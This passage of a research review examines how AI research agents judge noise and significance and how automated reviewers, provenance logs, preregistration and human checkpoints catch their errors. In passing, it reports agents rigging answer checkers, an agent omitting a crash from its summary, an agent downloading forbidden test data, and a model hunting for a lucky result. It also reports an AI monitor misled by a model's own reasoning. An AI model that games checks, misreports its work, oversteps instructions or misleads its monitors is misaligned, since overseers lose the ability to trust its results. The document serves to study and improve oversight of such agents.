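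The transcripts fit this explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely reran an experiment with a different seed. Its multiplier on seven tasks was 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so ignoring noise did not stop it from performing at about the level of the best expert. The paper does not count how often the models or the experts misjudged significance.

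Ignoring noise also does less harm in these tasks than it would in most research, because scoring adds little noise and the final result comes from a test set that played no part in the search. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model did not know the metric and had to devise its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With four tasks, that drop is not statistically significant. The human baseline still came from experts who knew the metric, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people who also lacked it. Research on honesty resembles these harder versions because it has to rely on stand-in scores.

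More thinking seems to improve the models' habits. When a modified scaffold stopped Opus 5.0 from sitting idle between experiments, the model often wrote numerical predictions and criteria for abandoning the experiment before seeing a result. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested a related skill, judging experiments before anyone has run them. Six frontier models proposed 415 small experiments to follow up seven papers on language processing, forecast whether each would succeed, and ranked them. A separate program then tried to run them all. The models' top choices were more likely than random picks to be the experiment that AI auditors valued most, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment the model had proposed. Models may look better in *TasteVal*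 because they learned from each result before choosing the next experiment.

### Conclusions from experiments

Two older benchmarks came closer to testing how agents interpret data. For *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), 11 experienced analysts worked independently on 12 datasets, including the one on football referees and red cards. Its answer key combines all the choices the analysts could justify, so an agent can get credit for any defensible approach. The best agent, which ran on GPT-4o, scored 44.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its choices that were defensible with the share of the defensible choices it found. But BLADE does not test how agents interpret the results of an analysis.

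*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores the conclusions that agents draw from experiments. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2024. The agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and answer the question. A language model scores the design, the code and the conclusion separately, and another program checks whether the code runs.

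OpenAI's o3-mini had the best conclusion score, at 21%. It got everything right, with code that ran, in 0.5% of tasks. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

The paper also reports that 26.18% of conclusion errors were missing or underdeveloped conclusions and 19.66% were incorrect interpretations. These are shares of the failures that Kon and colleagues recorded in the conclusion phase, where the categories add up to about 99%. They are not shares of all tasks or conclusions, so they don't show that agents misread a fifth of their experiments. A language model sorted the failures into categories, some of which overlap. Many of the missing conclusions may have had nothing to do with inference, because an agent whose code never ran has no results to interpret.

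An agent can also get the conclusion right without doing the experiment. Kon and colleagues warn that agents sometimes gave plausible conclusions without a valid experiment to support them, and recommend counting a conclusion only if the design is also sound.

The answer key comes from the original paper, so if the paper's claim that one method is better rests on a single seed, an agent that correctly reported the result as inconclusive would probably lose marks. One task asks for a speech recogniser that gets fewer than 1% of words wrong, and the example solution makes one error in 240 words. With a test set that small, two errors would still pass but three would fail. Even one error in 240 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.3%, so an agent could pass by retraining until a run met the threshold by chance.

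### Checking claims against real logs

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models and scores the research process. It draws on 119 existing logs from agents run on three other benchmarks. A language model picks out the agent's stated beliefs, and a program links each one to the experiments that tested it. An agent gets credit only for claims it backed up with an experiment.

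In 16 of the runs, the logs contain the result of each experiment, so the researchers could check the agents' verdicts. The table gives the share of experiments that beat the run's best result so far:

| What the agent concluded | Speeding up model training (310 experiments) | Chip design (150 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| It was an improvement | 16% | 29% |
| It was no improvement | 1% | 20% |
| It gave no verdict | 3% | 31% |

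On the training task, the agents' verdicts were somewhat informative, but about five out of six claimed improvements were false. Shi and colleagues explain that rerunning the same configuration changed the score by more than most of the agents' modifications did. Sixty percent of follow-up experiments on this task built on a false improvement. On the chip task, an experiment that the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be a real improvement than one it said nothing about.

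When an agent said a version was better than its starting point, the table counts the claim as false unless the version also beat everything else in the run, so some claims counted as false may have been right. The 460 experiments come from only 16 runs, which makes the percentages less certain than the counts suggest.

An agent can finish with a good score despite many false verdicts. Across the tasks, the number of steps in a run had almost no correlation with its final rank (0.03), while the number of new ideas the agent tested in the second half had a correlation of 0.53. Testing many ideas seems to help even when the agent often misjudges which of them worked.

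The method depends on what the agent writes down. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 on the measure of whether experiments answer stated questions, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5, largely because Claude's logs omit its reasoning. The scores therefore can't show which model reasons better.

An outside test of Claude Mythos Preview likewise found real discoveries alongside weak inference. Anthropic reports that an early version of the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning problem, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the same four, although nobody had attempted the full task as a human baseline. In the logs, they saw the model test hypotheses and debug failures competently, but they also saw it judge its own ideas poorly, do too little hypothesis testing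 and draw overconfident conclusions. They attribute its failure to find the fifth insight to these faults and a shortage of time.

A difference of four insights to two on a single problem could easily be due to chance. The description of the model's faults is more useful than the count, but the card doesn't report how often those faults occurred. The testers add that the problem may have been unusually easy to check, with a clear goal and fast feedback, which is also true of TasteVal.

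### What no test covers

The next table compares how the main tests score four kinds of error. "Yes" means the test scores the error directly. "Partly" means the error can lower the score but usually isn't scored separately.

| Test | Noise | Multiple comparisons | Confounding | Causal claims | Logs of real experiments | Human baseline | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatEval | Theory only | Theory only | Theory only | Theory only | No | No | Early 2026 |
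| BLADE | No | No | Partly | No | No | Experts wrote the answer key | 2024 |
| CausalPitfalls | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Early 2025 |
| Tampered ML | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Mid-2026 |
| Liu's forecasting test | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Late 2026 |
| EXP-Bench | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Early 2025 |
| TasteVal | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Late 2026 |
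| Open-Endedness Bench | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Mid-2026 |
| Mythos Preview outside test | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Rough estimate | April 2026 |
| Shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Mid-2026 |

No test directly scores confounding or causal claims in the logs of real experiments. Existing tests score them in written proposals or simulated data, where the researchers know the right answer because they put it there. Only Liu's simulated returns directly test multiple comparisons, and the agent there chooses among eight predictors, whereas a research agent may try hundreds of variants.

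The human baselines are just as limited. Only TasteVal had people and models do the same work under the same conditions, and it measured efficiency. Nobody has measured how often human researchers would announce a false improvement on the training-speed task, where the noise is larger than most of the effects. Without that comparison, the 16% figure is poor in absolute terms but doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

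The benchmarks are also noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found enough variation between single runs that a gap of two or three points between agents that each ran once may disappear in a rerun.

A better test would use real logs whose key experiments have since been rerun often enough to know which gains were real. Agents and researchers would read the same logs and say which conclusions the logs support. Jaffe and Sherburn have already done part of this work, rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds to find out how predictable experimental results are. Comparing such reruns with the original scores would show which logged gains were luck.

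Outsiders would have trouble building this test from published systems, because the logs that would show an agent's discarded runs are often missing. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined for their survey, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. About 67% disclose how they selected the results they report. That last figure is rough, because a second person who rated ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the first rater on selection for only six.

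## Automated reviewers as a check

People can't read every log that research agents produce, so some teams now have other models check the work. The errors these reviewers can find depend on what they can read and run. A *text-only reviewer* reads the finished paper. An *artifact reviewer* also reads the code, result files and logs. A *rerunning reviewer* runs all or part of the experiment again.

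| Error | Text-only reviewer | Artifact reviewer | Rerunning reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain within the noise | Only if the paper reports the seeds and the scatter | Yes | Yes, with new seeds |
| Discarded runs | No | Yes, if the log is complete | Sees the gain shrink, but not why |
| Confounder | Only if the paper mentions it | Usually | Only by changing the setting in question |
| Data leakage | Rarely | Often | Only with clean data |
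| Unsupported cause | Yes, if the paper describes its experiments | Yes | Yes, by running the missing experiment |
| Number that differs from the log | No | Yes | Partly, since a new score also contains noise |

Discarded runs and analyses don't appear in the paper, which is why an AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports by Miao and colleagues' agents with opposing beliefs. In Luo and colleagues' test, an auditor with access to the logs and code caught roughly twice the share of such cases as one without it.

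Working code doesn't prove that the reported numbers came from it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the badges conferences award for working code certify only that the code can produce results. An author could submit working code but report scores from a luckier run. The paper also cites a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers from security conferences, of which only about 18% came with working code.

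Rerunning the same code with new seeds shows whether a score was due to luck, but it repeats any data leakage or confounder in the original experiment. Older models also struggled to reproduce results. In a comparison led by Brodeur, AI-led teams reproduced 37% of the published results they attempted and found fewer errors than human teams did.

### Planted errors in economics papers

The best scores for automated reviewers come from economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a project that used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, too many to check by hand. They wrote a codebook of errors, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and tested 80 reviewer configurations on papers with planted errors. Their main measure is *recall*, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds.

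Eighteen months before the September 2026 report, the first reasoning models caught about 30% of errors. The best models caught five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in July. The lowest cost of catching half the errors fell about 90-fold within a year.

The 99% applies to papers with one planted error each, and recall falls when a paper contains several. The reviewers' confidence scores are too poorly calibrated to show which papers a person can safely skip.

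A reviewer also needs high *precision*, the share of its flags that are real errors, because a model could raise its recall by flagging more. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the findings of Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it. The precision results therefore come from a different model than the 99% recall.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If a share p of claims are wrong, and the reviewer flags a share r of the wrong claims and a share f of the correct ones, its precision is

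p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose an automated reviewer flags 99% of wrong claims (r) and 10% of correct ones (f). If half the claims are wrong, its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 91%. If 20% are wrong, roughly the rate at which the papers in *Into the Unknown* failed individual integrity criteria, precision is 71%. If 2% are wrong, it is 17%, or about five false alarms for every real error. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports the same effect for programs that look for invented citations. When 2% of citations are invented, one in every six to ten flags from the best programs is right, and fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive.

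The 99% may not carry over to machine learning logs. A planted error changes a finished study, so it often contradicts something else in it. An agent's own error can run consistently through the code, the scores and the text. The economist Alexis Akira Toda tried several models on four published theory papers, each with a real error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model located an error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). The test was small, used models from before July 2026 and covered proofs instead of data, but it suggests that planted errors are easier to find.

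Agents' machine learning papers also tend to have several faults at once. Those in *Into the Unknown* failed an average of 3.5 integrity criteria each, so CRED's harder test is closer to the normal case. A typical policy evaluation analyses existing data, whereas a research agent generates its own data and chooses each experiment after seeing the previous results. A codebook for policy papers is unlikely to cover lucky seeds or unequal training budgets. Confounding matters in both fields, so skill at spotting it is the most likely to transfer.

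### What changes when the reviewer sees the files

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared text-only and artifact reviewers on the same papers. In its test, ResearchArena, three agents each wrote 39 papers on 13 computer science topics. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool, scored the text of each paper from 0 to 10. The same three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code and logs. Two of the researchers also checked every paper by hand.

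| Agent | Text-only score | Score with artifacts | Papers that did not match their artifacts | Papers with underpowered experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

On text alone, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference (5.42). But Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for such a conference.

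The drop in scores is weaker evidence for the value of reading the files than it looks. The two reviews used different models and instructions, so some of the drop may come from stricter reviewers. The drop also doesn't match the rate of mismatches, since Claude Code's scores fell as much as Kimi Code's with less than half as many mismatches. No human papers went through the artifact review, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

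Comparing types of project is more convincing, because a reviewer's general strictness cancels out. The text-only reviewer scored Codex's GPU projects 0.61 points higher than its CPU projects, and Kimi Code's 0.20 higher. With the files available, the GPU projects scored lower than the CPU projects, by 0.03 points for Codex and 0.50 for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues explain that GPU projects produce more polished papers but are harder to carry out correctly.

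The text-only reviewer was also poor at judging human papers. It gave accepted ICLR papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. If the scores are roughly normal, it would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers' average scores for the two groups differed by 1.52 points, but this overstates their advantage because the conference used their scores to decide which papers to accept.

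Both automated reviews were more generous than human reviewers would be. For example, they listed honesty about a negative result as a strength. An honest report of an underpowered experiment can therefore score well even though the results are inconclusive.

### Organised records

Access to the logs helps only if the reviewer can find the relevant entry. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every query, result and code version in a structured tree. They took 50 claims from the system's project on classifying variable stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditing agent to find the altered claims and cite evidence. They repeated the test with different sets of altered claims.

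GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 as the auditor, but only 0.268 when it was given just the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the low score probably means that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged few claims when it had no evidence to cite.

Scores were lower on the records of two other systems, although those records usually contained the evidence. One system, Kosmos, left 50 bundles of notebooks and notes. Its altered report gave the coverage of one set of observations as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary only pointed to the file containing the true value. The other system was an ordinary coding agent that left its logs and files in a single working directory. Its altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate the model. All three auditors missed this because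 the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

These results suggest that organised *provenance*, the traceable link from a reported number to the run and file that produced it, makes an audit much more accurate. But the three systems differed in more than how they organised their records, and the claims came from different reports. Queen and colleagues checked that the difficulty and type of the altered claims did not explain the gap. A better-controlled test would shuffle DiscoveryAgent's own records into one folder and repeat the audit. All the planted errors contradicted the trace by design, so the score measures whether the report matches the record, not whether the research was sound.

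The auditor did find one real problem, in a separate project on proteins. It traced some saved predictions to a download of held-out test data, which the research agent had been told to avoid. The team went back to the last clean checkpoint, blocked the download and continued.

In a small trial, eight scientists had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had an auditing agent and full records found an average of 3.5 each, while the four who had only the paper and code found one in total. However, 19 of the first group's 33 findings matched no planted error, and some of those were probably false alarms.

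### Running the criticisms

In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released *A Society of AI Scientists*, the largest test so far of agents checking each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. They wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open language models. Human operators chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

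One laboratory set up a journal with AI referees, which produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, about four cents each. Its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The objections were therefore almost useless for telling whether an author had dealt with a flaw.

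A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' labels were informative, but half of the "major" criticisms did not invalidate the paper's conclusion, and a fifth of the "minor" ones did. An editor could not have identified these cases from the text alone. These fractions are approximate because some of the scripts may have tested a criticism badly, and criticisms of the same paper are not independent.

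Reading the code also worked well. At one point the referees were offline because the journal had run out of credit. The editor, itself an agent, read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that verified answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was not statistically significant.

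That agent could evidently find the leak once something prompted it to look. Twenty of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected their work before publishing it, making 32 corrections in total. This is good evidence that agents will admit mistakes, but it doesn't show what share of their mistakes they found. Agents also don't always fix the experiment when criticized. After the self-reviews that Kirgis and colleagues observed, the agents mostly added caveats.

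The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to output files. Auditing agents recomputed headline findings from the saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. A ledger like this is most useful if agents record each link as they write, because tracing numbers afterwards is unreliable when the files are large. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed this with shifted values, and *PaperAnchor* (2026) finds that a check strict enough to reject shifted values also rejects almost all the real ones.

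Recomputing a score from saved outputs doesn't test whether the score would hold with a new random seed, or whether the paper's interpretation of it is correct. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a service refuses requests because it has received too many, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Those numbers could all have been in the ledger, in which case recomputing them wouldn't have exposed the mistake. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed.

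Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the AI agents produced rigorous research. The evidence is a blinded comparison with 202 human preprints, in which two Gemini models rated the agents' papers about two points higher for rigour on a 10-point scale. But these models read only the text, and all 21 hosted text-only judge configurations in the same study failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results.

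### The argument that output is not enough

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, argue that even a perfect reader would miss some faults. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a study may make its claim depends partly on what the researchers had approved before it ran.
2. Studies with different approved plans can leave behind identical papers, code and data.
3. A reviewer who sees only that output has to treat the identical packages alike.
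4. So the reviewer can't reliably tell an acceptable study from an unacceptable one in such cases, however capable it is.

Suppose one laboratory plans five seeds per setting for the honesty experiment and reports all five. Another plans twelve, submits only the best five, and deletes the other runs from its log. The two submitted packages look the same. If a reviewer rejects such a package with probability q, it wrongly rejects the honest laboratory's package with probability q and wrongly accepts the other's with probability 1 − q. These error rates add up to 1, so a better model can lower one only by raising the other. The argument also applies to artifact reviewers whenever the author decides which logs they see.

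Waks and Glocker therefore propose a *study contract*, which fixes the planned runs, the metrics and the scope of the claim in advance and links them to a record of the runs actually carried out. An agent could still adapt its experiments, but only under the contract's rules.

One paper tested 18 models from three companies on eight study packages, each of which had a sound version and a version with a planted fault. Six of the faults left a contradiction in the package, such as unequal training budgets, and 16 to 18 models flagged each one. The other two faults were omissions: an undeclared data split, which two models flagged, and a missing results file, which one model flagged.

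The prompt partly explains the low figures for the missing items. It listed both kinds of omission as possible defects, but it also included an instruction to abstain if the package didn't contain enough information. The models flagged 104 of the 144 cases with faulty packages and abstained or failed to answer in the rest, so they never declared a faulty package sound. A simple program with access to the approved plan caught all eight faults, but it also had a rule written for each fault, so the comparison doesn't show that programs are better reviewers.

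The best reply is that researchers want to know whether the claim is true, and a reviewer that reruns the experiment can test that without knowing the plan. It can train both versions with new seeds, and if the honesty gain appears again, the deleted runs no longer matter much. Waks and Glocker accept that complying with a contract does not show that a claim is true. This reply is stronger in machine learning than in fields where nobody can collect the data again.

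An adequate rerun could take several times as much compute as the original ten runs, though, because the honesty experiment needed about 24 runs per setting to detect a two-point gain reliably. A rerun would also leave a confounder in place unless the reviewer knew to change it. A reviewer could use less compute by rejecting any paper that arrives without a plan and a complete log. That policy would work, but the reviewer would then need more than the paper's output to check it.

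### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

A reviewer can also have all the necessary evidence and miss an error for the same reason the author did. Suppose an agent overlooks 20% of its errors and corrects the rest, and a reviewer would also overlook 20% of the original errors. Then 4% of the original errors get through if the reviewer's misses are independent of the agent's, and 20% get through if both miss the same ones. When both miss a share m and their misses have correlation c, the share that gets through is m² + c × m × (1 − m). With a correlation of 0.5, that is 12%.

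A benchmark with planted errors measures a reviewer's recall on errors in general, but not on the errors that the author missed. Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss 20% of errors. The reviewer's recall on the errors that the author missed is then 80% if their misses are unrelated, 40% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and zero if they miss the same errors.

The evidence for shared blind spots is suggestive but mostly indirect. Maier reports that many of the 936 agents ran on the same model families and shared blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a team in a protein design competition that gave one agent a separate reviewer role. This helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. OpenAI found that when its code reviewer had less time to think, its recall fell faster on code written by OpenAI's own model than on code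 written by people. Either shared blind spots or subtler bugs in the model's code could cause that. The test counted only problems that people had already found, so it may have missed faults that neither the model nor its users noticed.

An author's explanation can mislead a reviewer too. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) cites an incident report in which Anthropic used an AI monitor to search more than 140,000 transcripts for misbehaviour during security tests. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, in which Claude argued that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. A reviewer from another company might have been persuaded just as easily.

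*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences run the submitted code themselves and give reviewers an account generated from the results instead of the author's own. Withholding everything the author wrote would go too far, because private notes can be the best evidence of a fault. Claude Mythos Preview openly wrote in its notes, during its 160 extra experiments, that it was looking for a lucky measurement. A reviewer could form a first judgement from the runs and read the notes afterwards.

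A reviewer from a different model family should reduce the overlap. According to Torres, MoltJournal, another journal for AI agents, uses one where possible. But such a reviewer can't supply missing evidence. Nearly all of the 18 models in Waks and Glocker's test, which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, failed to flag the same two omissions.

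## Human checkpoints before and after the results

A person supervising a research agent can't check every step, but can require the agent to stop at a few points and produce something specific. The table lists six of these checkpoints in order. The first two must be in place before the agent sees any results.

| Checkpoint | Mainly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the hypothesis, metric and analysis plan | Choices made after seeing the scores; confounders visible in the design | Code that departs from the plan |
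| Log every run automatically | Discarded runs and undisclosed reruns | A bad comparison, correctly recorded |
| Confirm the winner on fresh seeds | Lucky scores | Confounders, data leakage, wrong explanations |
| Trace headline numbers to files | Invented and misplaced numbers | Real numbers from a faulty or cherry-picked analysis |
| Ask for the test that could refute the claim | Guesses stated as facts; unsupported causes | Errors that nobody thinks to test |
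| Expert review | Wrong formulas and implausible results | Small errors in long records; missing items |

### Approving the plan

For the honesty experiment, a half-page plan would be enough. The agent writes that it expects the new loss term to raise the honesty score, that refusals count as failures, and that it will score the final checkpoint of every run. It also commits to training 24 models per setting for 1,000 steps each, and to repeating any run that a machine failure interrupts. A supervisor can read the plan in a few minutes and reject a confounded design at this stage. If the agent later leaves out the refusals, anyone can detect the omission by comparing its report with the plan.

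*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, published in June 2026, offers a template for such plans. It is meant for experiments on AI agents, but a research agent faces most of the same choices. Before the experiment, researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the rule for handling unusable replies, the main outcome and the statistical test. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. They can still adapt the design as they go if they write down the rule first, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. This suits research agents, which can't list all their experiments in advance.

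In the paper, Michelle Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment to show how much freedom a plan removes. Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect, depending on the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost used to limit how many versions anyone could try. He is replying to researchers who call it pointless for such experiments. A better objection is that a researcher can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Disclosing the pilot work solves this only if the researcher is honest. With a research agent, the scaffold can supply the record of pilot work from its own log, so nobody has to trust the agent's account.

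The evidence that preregistration works comes from research on people. In a large project that repeated published psychology studies, 97% of the originals had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if they involve less p-hacking. Careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preregistration. The paper does not test its template.

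*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports preregistered experiments that agents helped design and run. Before opening each experiment's seeds, the researchers froze its plan with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the document. They also tested every analysis script on data with a known answer before using it on the results, and a program checked each reported number against the logged files. This shows that a small team can combine several checkpoints, but without a comparison project, the number of errors they prevented is unknown.

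### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration is weakest when a language model does the measuring, for example by grading answers for honesty. A researcher can try twenty grading prompts in an afternoon and register the most favourable one. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. Settle the procedure using current models.
2. Register it, together with a rule for which future models qualify.
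3. Wait for the first qualifying release.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to judge whether a new model qualifies. In the ten months the study covered, someone registering on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models estimated what share of some peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, which should be zero. In the other, models judged whether people ate fewer calories on the first or second of two days, and the second day was lower half the time. The researchers varied the prompts and settings in 11 ways and called a configuration a "hack" if it moved the answer at least three points in the desired direction. Of the hacks that worked on one model, 74% failed on the next release in the first task and 73%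 in the second. In the researchers' preregistered test, six of seven hacks failed.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a shift of three points on 100 items is well within the noise. In the calorie task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reached the threshold. If success on one model did not predict success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail anyway, and 73% did. So choosing a favourable configuration gained the researcher almost nothing, which is the proposal's aim. But a false result still had about a one-in-four chance of passing, so the registered plan also needs a proper significance test. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for significance. In the peer-review task, hacks carried over to the next model about twice as often as chance would predict (26% against 12%), but this is based on only six cases.

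Waiting for a newer model is not enough, because the researcher could search for a favourable configuration on it too. At least one configuration still produced a hack on four of the six models released after the researchers registered their plan.

An experiment that trains its own models doesn't need the wait, since nobody has seen the score from an unused seed.

### Good plans and faulty code

Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent carries it out. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), compared planning with execution. Researchers in London had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work with data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, for which a published analysis supplied reference answers. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote and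 carried out its own analysis plan, and in the last nine it followed a plan written by the researchers.

All nine of the agent's own plans chose the right statistical methods, but the two best plans led to the worst results. One plan treated eyesight as a continuous measurement, but the code treated it as categories and crashed. The other left the number of injections out of the formula, but the code included it.

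Seven of these nine runs also wrongly excluded the same 184 of 5,978 eyes because the code used a strict limit, such as "greater than" where it needed "greater than or equal to". A supervisor who had repeated the analysis as a check would probably have got the same wrong number and taken it as confirmation.

The researchers' plan stated the limits, and seven of the eight completed runs that used it had the right number of eyes. The plan also told the agent to leave out the number of injections and explained why, but the agent included it anyway. In four of the eight runs, an estimate that should have been 1.43 came out between 1.22 and 1.26. Whoever approves the plan therefore also needs to compare it line by line with the formula in the code.

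### Logging every run

One of the JMIR runs crashed, and the agent's summary described a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. An automatic log would have recorded both the crash and the rerun. Such a log also records how many variants were tried, which is needed to correct for multiple comparisons, and preserves unfavorable runs that the agent might leave out. In Luo and colleagues' test, access to the logs and code made such selection much easier to catch.

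The scaffold should write the log, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the training script records each successful run in one file, and the scaffold records everything else in another, including invalid proposals, crashes and the agent's decision to stop. Queen and colleagues' system also labels each version of the code with the step that produced it, so a supervisor who finds a mistake can return to the last sound version.

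If the runs with the loss term trained for longer than the others, the log will record this correctly, but someone still has to notice it. The log will also omit metrics that the agent looked at and ignored, unless the scaffold records what the agent reads.

### Confirming the winner on fresh seeds

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* has an explicit rule for accepting a result. A model proposes changes to a program that learns to steer a spacecraft. After the search, the scaffold reruns the leading configurations on fresh seeds and accepts one only if

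average on fresh seeds − baseline average ≥ 2 × standard deviation of the baseline,

with the sign reversed if lower scores are better. Every fresh run must also satisfy the safety limits. The researchers tested the system on two tasks, using ten seeds for the baseline and ten fresh ones for each candidate:

| Task (lower is better) | Baseline | Best single run in the search | Accepted configuration, fresh seeds | Gain in baseline standard deviations |
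|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target (metres from it) | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 0.094 | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 15.0 |
| Docking around an obstacle (score) | 8.45 ± 1.55 | 0.33 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 5.2 |

In both tasks, the configuration with the best single run did worse than another on fresh seeds. In the docking task, that configuration averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so its original result of 0.33 was lucky.

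With ten seeds on each side, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.45 standard deviations, so a useless change would satisfy the rule less than once in 1,000 tries. With only two baseline runs and two fresh runs, a useless change would pass about 15% of the time, because the noise estimated from two runs is often far too small.

The rule also rejects many real improvements. Even with ten seeds per condition, a true gain of exactly two standard deviations passes only about half the time. The honesty term's two-point gain, with a scatter of 2.4, would pass about 4% of the time. Missing this many real improvements is acceptable only if the supervisor is looking for large gains.

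Passing doesn't make the comparison fair either. In the docking task, the gain came mostly from giving the program more demonstrations and longer training than the baseline had. The gain is real and useful, but crediting it to a new design would be wrong, and running more seeds wouldn't reveal that error. The agent also searched only once per task, so the results don't show whether a second search would do as well.

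### Tracing headline numbers

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. The agent chooses which analyses to run, but ordinary code calculates every number. A program rejects the agent's reports if a required section is empty or if any table or figure doesn't link to the output of an analysis tool.

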